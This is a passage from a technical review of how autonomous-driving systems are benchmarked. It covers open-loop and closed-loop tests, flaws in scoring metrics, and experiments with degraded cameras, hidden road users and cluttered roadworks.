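| Bench2Drive | Closed-loop | 220 simulated routes of about 150 m | Share of the route completed, minus penalties |
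| Longest6 v2 | Closed-loop | 36 simulated routes of about 2 km | The same |

### Prediction error and driving quality

Developers used to judge steering networks by their average error on recorded drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to find out whether a low error meant good driving. The networks differed in depth, loss function and training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours of simulated driving. The team measured each network's steering error on recordings, then had it drive 25 trips in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The networks only steered, while a program using exact data about the scene controlled the throttle and brake.

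In a town and weather that were new to the networks, squared error was a poor predictor of the share of trips they completed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the two had a strength of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Measuring the error on recordings with artificial disturbances to the steering raised this to 0.54, and using three cameras, two of them pointing to the sides, raised it to 0.77. These recordings show the road from the kinds of positions and angles that a car reaches as its errors compound.

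Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed usually turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake lasts only a moment, so it barely changes an average over thousands of frames.

Newer networks can still drive worse even as their plans get closer to human paths. In Da Col and colleagues' 2026 tests, further training brought one network's plans much closer to human paths but halved its driving score.

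### Driving without looking at the road

The usual open-loop test for networks such as UniAD was nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. In 2023 two teams showed that a system could do well on it without seeing the road. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, gave a small network the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. Its plans were on average about 20% closer to the human driver's path than those of networks that used sensor data.

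The past path came from the human driver, so it might have revealed what the driver was about to do. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore left it out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current motion and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and with VAD, a similar network that represents the road as lines. They also tested a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed.

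| System | Average distance from human path | Paths that hit a road user or object | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
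| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

On the two usual measures, the network without cameras did about as well as the best of the others, because the car was driving straight in 73.9% of the data and its current speed and direction usually predict its next three seconds of travel well. The camera-based networks had learned to use the same shortcut, which is the kind of causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described. When Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's images with blank ones, it could no longer detect anything, yet its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they kept the real images but set VAD's speed input to 100 m/s, the distance rose to 208 m.

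Li and colleagues added the kerb measure because the usual measures barely penalised a path that left the road. It also exposed a fault in UniAD's classical planning step, which moves the path away from predicted obstacles. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it didn't account for kerbs, so the share of paths that hit one rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

When the team trained a simple camera-based planner to draw an explicit map of the road as well, its kerb collisions fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. Its average distance from the human path nearly doubled, from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, so it did worse by the older measure. The map helped most in turns, where other collisions fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but turns were only 13% of the test.

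Some researchers still consider open-loop tests useful. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) attributes the tests' weaknesses to the mix of scenes and the choice of measures, and points out that testing without a simulator lets researchers develop and compare methods quickly. Waymo's newer dataset changes both the scenes and the measure.

### Waymo's test of rare situations

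In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched Waymo's driving logs for situations such as a falling scooter, a flock of birds on the road or a police officer directing traffic. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, their software picked out 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. The system under test receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight, and has to plan the next five seconds of driving.

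There is often more than one good response to such a situation, so the score doesn't depend on a single human path. For each scene, trained raters gave marks out of ten to three different paths. They took off two points for danger, lawbreaking or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or slow progress. A plan close enough to one of these paths earns its full mark, and a plan further away earns

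s · 0.1^(d − 1)

Here s is the path's mark. To find d, divide the plan's sideways and lengthways distances from the path by their tolerances and take the larger ratio. Three seconds ahead, the tolerances are 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways at 40 km/h or more, and half that at walking pace. If the path has a mark of 10 and the plan is 1.2 m to one side at 40 km/h, d is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The evaluators take the best match among the three paths, average the results at three and five seconds, and raise anything below 4 to 4.

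Because of that minimum, a plan that hits a pedestrian can score the same as a sensible plan that no rater considered. Waymo ranks entries by their average score over 11 types of situation, which hides such differences. In principle, an average of 8.1 could come from perfect scores in just over two-thirds of the scenes and the minimum in the rest.

The best method that Xu and colleagues describe, a vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning with the raters' score as the reward, scored 7.986 in 2025. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open. *DriveMA* (2026), a vision-language-action model, reached 8.079 in May. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135, the highest published result so far. Its system uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with a controller that adjusts, at each of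 ten steps, how strongly the model's written reasoning guides the path. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on a different vehicle with different cameras, so the system first converts Waymo's images to suit the model.

A much smaller network without a language model does almost as well. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that scored 8.110 in November. It learned by imitation and a scoring loss, without labels for objects or lanes. The planner proposes 64 paths from a coarse summary of four camera images. It then calculates where each path would run through the images and uses the full detail in those areas to correct and rank the paths.

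Which parts of an image the network examines in detail matters more than how much of the image it examines. On Waymo's validation scenes, GGDriver scored 7.87 with the coarse summary alone and 8.07 when it also examined the areas along each candidate path. Examining every image in full detail gave 7.98, and examining random areas lowered the score to 7.71. The method's weakness is that it has only the coarse summary for anything outside the candidate paths, such as a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road.

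In these results, a plan's distance from the human path also had little to do with the raters' opinion of it. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the plans of a network called FROST-Drive were on average 3.57 m from the human path over five seconds, and those of AutoVLA were 2.96 m from it. Yet FROST-Drive got the higher rater score, 7.86 against 7.56.

Waymo checked its score against simulation by having a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it (*WOD-E2E*, 2026, supplement to the conference version). The raters' marks identified the path that did best in simulation 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance from the human path. This supports the raters' judgement of those paths, but it is weaker evidence about the systems on the leaderboard, because the simulated car followed fixed paths and never had to recover from its own mistakes.

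### Tests of live and outdated maps

Live-mapping networks can also score well by memorising streets. Researchers usually score these networks by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as more of the lane lines, road edges and crossings that a network draws match the surveyed ones. Lilja and colleagues (2024) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that over 80% of the validation and test samples in the nuScenes dataset lay within 5 m of a training sample, as did 40% of those in Argoverse 2, the other main dataset. A network could therefore recognise a street and reproduce the layout it learned in training, without working it out from the images.

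The team split both datasets again so that no test street appeared in the training data. On the new split, some networks scored more than 45 points lower, and several design choices that had seemed important, such as how image features are placed on the overhead grid, made much less difference.

The lower scores better indicate how well a car without a stored map would drive in a new town. On familiar streets, its network may in effect have a map stored in its weights. That map can go out of date like any other, but engineers can't inspect it or correct individual lanes. Networks that produce a path may also store maps this way, since Holtz and colleagues found signs in 2026 that their planner had memorised landmarks.

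A car with a stored map has to detect when the road no longer matches it. For *Trust, but Verify* (2021), John Lambert and James Hays built the first public dataset for this task from nine months of driving by a self-driving fleet in six North American cities. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they altered the maps, for example by deleting a crossing or changing a lane marking, and trained networks to detect mismatches between the maps and the camera images. Training on these artificial changes carried over to real ones, though far from perfectly.

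The rarity of real changes also makes a detector hard to use. Suppose the map is wrong at one place in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of the errors but gives a false alarm at 10% of the correct places. Only about one alarm in 112 would be real. A car that slowed at every alarm would almost always slow unnecessarily, while one that ignored the alarms would follow outdated lanes where the map was wrong. Combining reports from several cars reduces the problem for all but the first car to arrive.

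### Following the middle of the mapped lane

In 2023 a planner with hardly any learning won a competition on nuPlan, which tests planning alone by giving the software the lanes and the exact positions of other road users. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes the winner. The planner's core, PDM-Closed, finds the centre line of the mapped lane that leads to the destination. It combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to get 15 candidate paths, simulates each a few seconds ahead, and chooses the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

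PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 in closed-loop driving, well ahead of the learned planners in the comparison, but only 42 in the open-loop test, which rewards closeness to the human path. A small network that received only the centre line and the car's own motion had the best open-loop score, 86, but scored only 50 in closed loop. Learned planners had looked better than they were partly because researchers trained and judged them on similarity to human driving.

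The result showed how useful lane centres and a few rules are when the map is correct and perception is perfect. It did not test how either kind of planner performs when perception misses a pedestrian or a lane has been repainted. NAVSIM tests camera-based networks in a similar way. The network receives the images from one recorded moment and plans four seconds ahead. The software then moves the car along that plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

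Camera-based networks now score higher on NAVSIM than PDM-Closed, even though PDM-Closed is given exact information. In Sun and colleagues' table, PDM-Closed scores 89.1 and GGDriver 94.2. *WTR-Drive* (2026), which also uses only cameras, reports 94.66. UniAD, from 2023, would have scored 83.4.

This doesn't mean that cameras provide better information than an exact list of positions. Planners can't revise their plans in NAVSIM, and PDM-Closed was designed to revise constantly. GGDriver also has the advantage of having been trained to predict the test's scores. During training, NAVSIM's evaluation code scored GGDriver's candidate paths using the recorded positions and the map, so an explicit world model shaped its training even though it had no labels for objects or lanes.

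The best networks score almost as high overall as the recorded human driving, which gets 94.8, but they do less well at avoiding collisions. GGDriver gets 98.9 for avoiding collisions and 91.5 for progress, while the human drives get 100 and 87.5. The network makes up for some extra collisions by getting further in the same time, a trade few passengers would consider fair. The human collision score is also slightly inflated, because the traffic in the recording had already reacted to that driver.

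In *WTR-Drive*'s comparison, the best system with both cameras and lidar scores 91.2, below several with cameras alone. But that system also uses a much smaller image network than the leading ones, so the ranking can't show whether a car needs lidar.

A second version of NAVSIM adds difficult scenes and restarts the car from slightly different positions, with artificial images of what its cameras would see there. GGDriver scores only 48.6 on this version. The same method of examining the images scored 50.9 when added to another network. The two versions use different scenes and scoring formulas, so GGDriver's drop from 94.2 doesn't measure how badly it recovers from errors. After the restarts, however, its collision results became worse than those of the network it builds on, though it still scored better on progress.

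### Bench2Drive and its faults

Full closed-loop tests of camera-based driving take place mostly in CARLA. Chen and colleagues report that the top driving score on its public leaderboard rose from 8.94 out of 100 at launch to 79.95 a few years later, and the organisers have since introduced a harder version. Bench2Drive, now the most common test of this kind, has 220 short routes, each with one difficult situation, such as a merge or a blocked lane. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each violation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the success rate as the share of routes that the car completes in time without breaking any traffic rule.

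Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, ran eight published systems through the test again. The table gives six of them.

| System | Input | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite, handwritten rules | Exact positions and map | 96.6 | 91.2% |
| TFv6, imitation | Cameras and lidar | 94.5 | 85.9% |
| SimLingo, language model | Cameras | 87.7 | 71.2% |
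| CaRL, reinforcement learning | Exact positions and map | 81.8 | 57.3% |
| VAD | Cameras | 46.2 | 17.9% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 37.6 | 11.0% |

The driving score makes the leading systems look closer to perfect than they are. The 220 routes total only about 33 km, and TFv6 failed on about 31 of them, or about one failure per kilometre. The rate on ordinary roads would be much lower, because every test route contains a staged hazard.

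The figures for UniAD and VAD are from a corrected version of the test, because Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the controller in the original sometimes overrode the networks' steering. Both networks output a path, which Bench2Drive's standard controller turns into steering commands. The controller could replace the network's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, and in some situations it did so in more than half of all frames. This kept a network on course after its own errors but could also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

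The team measured the effect on a commonly used ten-route subset. Without the replacement steering, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. They also tested a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.6, within five points of both networks under the original rules. As with nuScenes, a system could get a respectable score on this closed-loop test without observing the road.

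The next route point was also much farther ahead in the test than in the training data, typically 65 m for UniAD instead of the usual 5 m or so. Using the training spacing raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. Some of UniAD's failures under the original rules were therefore due to the unfamiliar spacing, while the controller was responsible for some of its successes.

Bench2Drive's comfort score rewarded cars for standing still. It divided each drive into one-second pieces and counted the comfortable ones, so a stationary car kept gaining points. Errors in the units and sampling rate also made almost any movement count as uncomfortable. Across the eight systems, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97. UniAD and VAD had the two best comfort scores because they were stuck for nearly half the time. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the errors and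 scored comfort by distance driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

### Perfect information and raw sensors

The gap in performance between a system with perfect information about its surroundings and one that drives from sensor data gives some idea of how much imperfect perception worsens driving. On Bench2Drive, this gap is now small. TFv6, which uses sensor data, is two points behind PDM-Lite, which has perfect information, in driving score and five behind in success rate. Perfect information also doesn't guarantee good driving, since CaRL has it and scores well below TFv6.

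TFv6 owes much of its success to the better expert program it learned from. Developers often train a sensor-based "student" in simulation by having it copy an expert that knows the exact state of the simulated world. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) explains why an expert that drives well can still be bad to learn from. The expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so the student learns to brake for no visible reason. The expert also knows every vehicle's exact speed, so it can leave tiny safety margins that are dangerous for a student that can only estimate speeds.

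The team limited the expert to road users visible to the student's cameras, and made it slow down at night and in heavy rain. The expert drove no better than before, but the student's score on the long routes of Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The student's score on Bench2Drive rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

The student also had trouble following its route. It received a single point on the route ahead and tended to steer straight for it. If the point was in the next lane, the student would swerve towards it regardless of the traffic. The team changed how the network combined this point with what it detected, and then gave it three points instead of one. These changes raised the scores to 42.1 on the long routes and 89.3 on the short ones. With a larger and more varied training set, the score on Bench2Drive reached 95.

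The same network could score 89 on the short routes and 42 on the long ones, mainly because penalties multiply and a longer route gives more chances to incur them. If a car kept 89% of its score over every 150 m, it would have about 21% left after 2 km. The actual score was higher, partly because hazards are further apart on the longer routes. A high score over 150 m is still a poor guide to how a car will do on a whole journey.

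Nguyen and colleagues found that cameras, lidar and radar together gave the best driving. Their comparison is fairer than one between TFv6 and SimLingo, which differ in training data and design as well as sensors. But the result applies only to CARLA's simulated sensors, which don't reproduce every kind of glare, dirt or false reflection.

CARLA's competitions have also had separate tracks for cars with and without an HD map. *Integrating Modular Pipelines with End-to-End Learning* (Rosero, Gomes and colleagues, *Sensors*, 2024) compared modular, end-to-end and hybrid agents on these tracks. Modular agents did best on the track with a map, and end-to-end agents did best on the one without. The paper's hybrid agent, which combined modular perception and control with a learned path planner, was competitive on both.

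This is expected, since a classical planner has little information to plan from without mapped lanes. But CARLA generates its roads and its HD maps from the same data, so the map is always right. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of a perfect map and leaves out the errors an outdated map would cause. It also compares whole agents built by different teams, which differed in more than the map.

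### The limits of these tests

Simulated traffic and images differ from real ones in ways that can favour either approach. In NAVSIM, a driver in the next lane never makes room for the car being tested, because the recording can't change. In CARLA, other vehicles do react, but according to a program. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test for Waymo's dataset because realistic simulation of its sensors would have taken too much computing power. Nguyen and colleagues improved their results on NAVSIM and Waymo's dataset by training on CARLA data first, so some of what a system learns in simulation transfers to reality. That makes simulation useful for training, but it doesn't show that failure rates in simulation predict real ones.

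The tests are also too small to measure rare failures. If a system passed all 220 of Bench2Drive's routes, its true failure rate on such routes could still be as high as 1.4%, at 95% confidence. Waymo's 1,505 test scenes would lower that limit to 0.2%. Both limits are far above the one-in-a-million rates that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had in mind, and current systems don't pass every scene anyway.

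Companies with cars on the road seldom enter these tests, and none of the scores above belongs to the software that drives customers in a Tesla, a Waymo or a Wayve. Researchers usually enter much smaller systems that use less visual input. GGDriver works from four images at a time, whereas Tesla's network takes in video. Even Waymo's baseline for its own dataset is a simplified research model. It combines all eight camera views into a single image of 768 by 768 pixels, uses no earlier frames, and was not trained on the company's internal driving data.

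## Experiments with blocked cameras, poor visibility, hidden road users and clutter

A benchmark score is an average over many scenes, so it is a poor measure of how a car drives when its view is poor. Researchers have therefore run experiments that deliberately degrade the view or fill it with things that are new to the software.

These experiments concern three problems that people often confuse. In sensor blockage, a sensor loses its input because of dirt, glare, fog or a fault. In scene occlusion, the sensors work normally but something stands between them and the hazard. With clutter, the sensors capture the hazard, but the software responds to the wrong thing because too much else is in view or the hazard looks too odd. Lidar can compensate for a muddy camera but not for scene occlusion, and it helps with an odd obstacle only if the software reacts to the laser points.

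The table shows how each problem could lead to a wrong path when a car meets the delivery van beside the roadworks.

| Problem | Situation | Learned camera system | Map-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor blockage | Low sun bleaches the van out of the image | The network fills the bleached area with what usually occupied it in training, often empty road, and plans a path through the van | The object list has no van in it, while the map still shows a clear lane |
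| Scene occlusion | The van's driver is about to step out from behind it | The network passes as fast as people did in the recordings, where hardly anyone stepped out | The planner keeps its usual distance from the van, because the driver isn't on the object list |
| Clutter | Cones, signs and a fallen ladder surround the van | The network responds to a familiar cue, such as a cone, and not to the free space | The software misclassifies the ladder or follows the mapped lane into the roadworks |

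### Blocked and degraded cameras

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) measured how camera faults affect perception by adding eight artificial faults, each at three strengths, to nuScenes images and testing 30 camera-based networks. The table shows how much of its normal detection score each of three networks kept, as a share.

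| Fault | DETR3D | BEVFormer | BEVerse (tiny version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 95% | 81% | 57% |
| Fog | 93% | 79% | 60% |
| Fewer colours | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Some cameras dead | 68% | 61% | 68% |
| Darkness | 66% | 49% | 13% |
| Motion blur | 63% | 52% | 57% |
| Random lost frames | 62% | 58% | 65% |
| Snow | 45% | 36% | 14% |

On clean images, BEVFormer scores 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for DETR3D. In the dark, BEVFormer drops to about 0.25, below DETR3D's 0.28, so choosing between them by their scores on clean images would give the worse detector at night. The small losses in fog are probably underestimates, because the artificial fog is a haze of a set thickness, whereas real fog hides distant objects first.

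Occupancy networks have the same weakness. The score of one such network, TPVFormer, fell from 0.52 to 0.19 in snow.

Adding lidar removed most of the loss from darkness. A camera-only version of the network BEVFusion scored 0.41 on clean images and 0.11 on dark ones, while the version with cameras and lidar scored 0.71 and 0.68. Lidar alone scored 0.69, so the combined version would have done slightly better in the dark if it had ignored the images. This gives some support to Musk's warning about conflicting sensors, but the difference was only about 0.01, while darkness lowered the camera-only score by 0.30.

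A network trained on both cameras and lidar can come to depend on one of them. When Xie and colleagues blanked all the images, the camera-lidar version of BEVFusion still scored 0.68. When they instead cut the lidar data to a 90-degree sector ahead, it scored 0.33, less than the version trained on cameras alone. With no lidar data at all, none of the camera-lidar networks worked. Developers who want one sensor to serve as a fallback for the other have to train the network with missing inputs.

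The team left snow and fog out of the combined tests because both also affect lidar. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MapBench, a benchmark for networks that draw live maps. Across eight camera faults, the camera-only networks kept between 41% and 57% of their normal accuracy on average, and snow did the most damage because it covers the markings. Every lidar-only network lost more than 80% of its accuracy in snow, which also scatters laser pulses.

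Combining cameras and lidar gave the best live maps in good conditions. But Hao and colleagues report that when all the cameras failed, accuracy dropped by 68.9% for HIMap, the most accurate network, compared with 40.0% for the older MapTR. Losing the lidar reduced the accuracy of both by about 42%. Neither benchmark included radar.

Using earlier frames helped a camera-only network called StreamMapNet, which kept 56% of its accuracy with them and 47% without them. *PriorEye* (2026) tests a learned planner that looks up stored visual features of its current location, which is something between this short memory and a stored HD map. Fingerprints and other marks on the lens harmed this planner less than they harmed one without the stored features. When the researchers supplied features from a place 500 m away, a version that relied entirely on the stored features lost 19.6% of its score, while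 a version that could fall back on a general memory lost 6.8%.

### Effects on the planned path

Poor detection matters only if it changes where the car goes. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that when a planner called BridgeAD received blank images on nuScenes, its average distance from the human path rose from 0.59 m to 2.76 m and its collision rate rose from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front camera working, the collision rate was 0.22%. BridgeAD was clearly using its cameras, unlike VAD in Li and colleagues' test with blank images.

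*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) finds that snow also harmed end-to-end planners more, on average, than fog or changes in brightness did.

*RoCA* (2025) reports mixed results from training a planner called SparseDrive on degraded images. In motion blur, this training cut the collision rate from 0.369% to 0.118%. In low light, it raised the rate from 0.145% to 0.228%, even though the planned paths moved closer to the paths human drivers took.

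Most of these tests degrade the whole image, so they mix the effect of a poorer picture overall with the effect of losing the one object that should change the plan. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) separated the two by taking nuScenes scenes with a road user in the car's path and adding artificial dirt or glare either over that road user or at the same height on the other side of the image. AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, received four frames from each of three cameras and planned the next five seconds.

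| Images | AutoVLA's collision rate |
|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% |
| Same dirt elsewhere | 16.9% |
| Strong glare over the hazard, all four frames | 20.9% |
| Same glare, latest frame only | 16.6% |
| Fog | 20.2% |
| Rain | 16.6% |

Dirt made a clear difference only when it covered the hazard. Where the dirt caused a new collision, 92% of AutoVLA's plans went farther than the plan for the clean images, by 5.4 m on average. The model seems to have treated the covered area as open road, as expected of a network with no category for "unknown". A planner with working degradation detection, the function that detects when a system's perception is no longer good enough, would have slowed down.

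Another model, Qwen-Drive, did slow down when dirt covered the hazard in daylight, and its collision rate hardly changed. In fog, which fades the whole image without hiding any one part, it kept its speed, and its collision rate rose from 2.4% to 11.1%. That increase is uncertain, because fog made no significant difference to either model on a separate set of scenes. Qwen-Drive's collision rate also rose by 2.8 percentage points when moderate glare covered a part of the image away from the hazard, so collisions didn't depend only on whether the hazard was hidden.

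In real night recordings, Qwen-Drive slowed only half as much. Its collision rate was 9 points higher when the dirt covered the hazard than when it was elsewhere.

These rates are artificial. AutoVLA's rate is 16% even on clean images, though the human drivers hit nobody, and a real car would revise its plan many times in five seconds. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates.

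Guo and Song also tried a simple repair that needs no training. Their software detects the blocked part of the image and fills it in from the last clean frame, or substitutes that whole frame if more than a quarter of the image is blocked. When dirt covered the hazard, this cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0%, using frames that were two seconds old. But the typical car in these scenes was moving at only 1.9 m/s. At a motorway speed of 30 m/s, it would have travelled 60 m since the last clean frame.

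Closed-loop tests in poor visibility are rarer. *WZPlanner* (2026) describes simulated drives past roadworks on a clear day, at dusk in fog and on a stormy night. In results pooled over 211 routes, a planner with cameras and lidar had the best driving score, while SimLingo, which uses a single front camera, completed the most routes successfully. The planners differ in more than their sensors, so these results don't show how much the lidar contributed.

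### Confident answers without a picture

A vision-language model could in principle report that it can't see. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DriveBench to test whether such models do. They asked 12 models questions about driving scenes, such as which way a particular car was moving. The models received clean images, images with one of 15 kinds of fault, or completely black images.

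On multiple-choice questions about other road users, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. With three possible answers, random guessing would get about 33%. Humans got 93.3% with clean images and did much worse with degraded ones, while most models' accuracy barely changed. On open questions about what the car should do, another language model graded GPT-4o's answers at 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 without.

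The models could do this because the questions gave clues, naming the camera and the object's position in the image, and because most traffic in the recordings goes straight ahead. The result therefore partly reflects a flaw in the test. Some models did depend on the images. The score of the largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the images were black.

When a question mentioned the fault, some models answered that they couldn't tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy in the dark fell by 13 points. Several models could also identify faults such as snow or motion blur when asked directly, but they rarely did so unprompted. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they were tested on answering questions rather than driving. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a fluent explanation, such as those Alpamayo generates, as proof that the cameras had a usable view.

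### Stopping within the visible distance

A car that does detect fog must still decide how far to slow down. If it travels at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

d = v·t + v²/2a

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a 1-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 30 m before the brakes act and 900/12 = 75 m while braking, or 105 m in all.

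Suppose fog limits detection to 60 m and a vehicle has stopped in the lane. The car uses up 30 m during the delay and has 30 m left to brake. Its speed on impact is

√(30² − 2 × 6 × 30) = √540 ≈ 23 m/s

or about 84 km/h. Solving the first equation for the speed at which the car needs exactly D metres to stop gives

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2aD)

For D = 60 m this is about 21.5 m/s (77 km/h), and the car would have had to slow to that speed before it had detected anything. Drivers and software often fail to do this, as in the crashes in fog, glare and dust that led US regulators to investigate Tesla's software.

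A radar that detected the stopped vehicle at 120 m would let the car stop with 15 m to spare. A prior map would show the bend beyond the fog but not the vehicle, so it wouldn't justify a higher speed.

A shorter delay also helps, and the length of the delay depends partly on the size of the network. *SWIFT* (2026) tests this on Bench2Drive by holding back a planner's commands. The driving score was 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 50.2 with 0.5 seconds and 11.3 with 1 second. Stopping distance explains only part of this drop, because steering corrections also arrive late. A full update of the scene takes 0.94 seconds in this system, so it runs the slow network in the background while a faster one drives.

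### Hidden road users

The stopping-distance calculation also applies on a clear day beside a parked van. If someone steps out 10 m ahead, a car with the same brakes and delay can stop in time only if it is travelling at 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) or less.

Some planners work out which parts of the road the sensors can't reach, place an imaginary road user at the edge of each hidden area, and choose a speed at which the car could still avoid a collision. Applied strictly, this method would bring the car almost to a halt beside every parked vehicle, since a person could always step out at the last moment. The planner therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the imaginary person can move, or on how likely it is that anyone is there.

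*Partially observable Markov decision processes* model that likelihood explicitly, and *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) cites several planners that use them. These planners keep a probability for each thing they can't observe and pick the action with the best expected outcome. They can also account for what an action would reveal, so a car may edge out to see past the van before deciding whether to overtake.

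An explicit world model suits these methods because a grid already separates free cells from unknown ones, and a map shows the crossings and side roads that people might come from. A learned planner has to pick up the same caution from examples, and Nguyen and colleagues found that an expert that knows about the hidden pedestrian provides bad examples.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an expert that avoids this. It slows gently to 4 m/s before it draws level with any object that might hide a pedestrian. Each scene has a second version in which nobody steps out, and the expert approaches identically in both. The student can then learn to slow down for the obstruction. With the braking and delay used above, a car travelling at 4 m/s stops in 5.3 m.

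Recorded drives contain few useful examples of conflicts with hidden road users. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) searched 33,648 of Waymo's recorded scenes and found only three suitable ones, so it added pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to the recordings. Its method separately controls when the hidden road user comes into view and when it would reach the car. The time between these two moments is the reaction window.

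When initially hidden cyclists were visible for longer, PDM-Closed, the mostly rule-based planner that won the nuPlan competition, had more time to avoid them, and its collision rate fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often as the time increased. The simulator removed hidden road users from the planners' input, so the experiment tested the planners' decisions and not their ability to recognise a cyclist in an image.

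Ma and colleagues also searched a library of 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would have avoided each collision. In some encounters, a safe manoeuvre existed after the road user appeared. In others, they found one only if the car acted earlier, so even a perfect reaction would probably have come too late. When they trained LatentDriver on the safe manoeuvres, its collision rate fell by 54.8 percentage points in encounters where reacting in time was possible. But with the hazard removed, the retrained planner covered 12.7 m less in eight seconds than it had before retraining, or about 1.6 m/s slower on average. Some of that slowing is sensible caution, but driving that slowly everywhere would annoy passengers and other drivers.

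A road user may also be visible at first and then become hidden. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a scene in which SparseDrive discarded a road user as soon as another vehicle covered it, then planned a path through the place where the hidden road user was heading. The paper's own network kept an estimate of the hidden road user's position and left more room. This is a single illustration, but the tracking step of a modular pipeline is designed to prevent this error.

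Closed-loop tests built from a car's own recordings may leave out hidden road users, since the car's cameras never captured them. *DriveE2E* (2025) measures the effect with scenes recorded by roadside sensors, which capture everyone at a junction. When the researchers deleted the road users that the car's cameras had missed, VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5. These small increases suggest that tests built from a car's own recordings are slightly too easy.

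### Roadworks, odd obstacles and lookalikes

In tests with clutter, the hazard is visible. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how driving systems respond to clutter, using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. One route in each pair contains a familiar situation, such as standard CARLA roadworks. The other has the same place and traffic with one thing changed, such as a missing warning sign or an unfamiliar obstacle, so any drop in performance comes from that change. The table gives the success rates of five systems.

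| System | Input | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0, learned planner | Exact positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D, handwritten rules | Exact positions | 97.0% | 95.3% |

PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, so its failures don't come from camera errors. It had learned to change lanes when traffic cones were present. When the team removed the cones from the roadworks but left the large warning sign, its score on those routes, which combines the driving score and the success rate, fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. Both are further cases of causal confusion, with roadside objects as the false cue.

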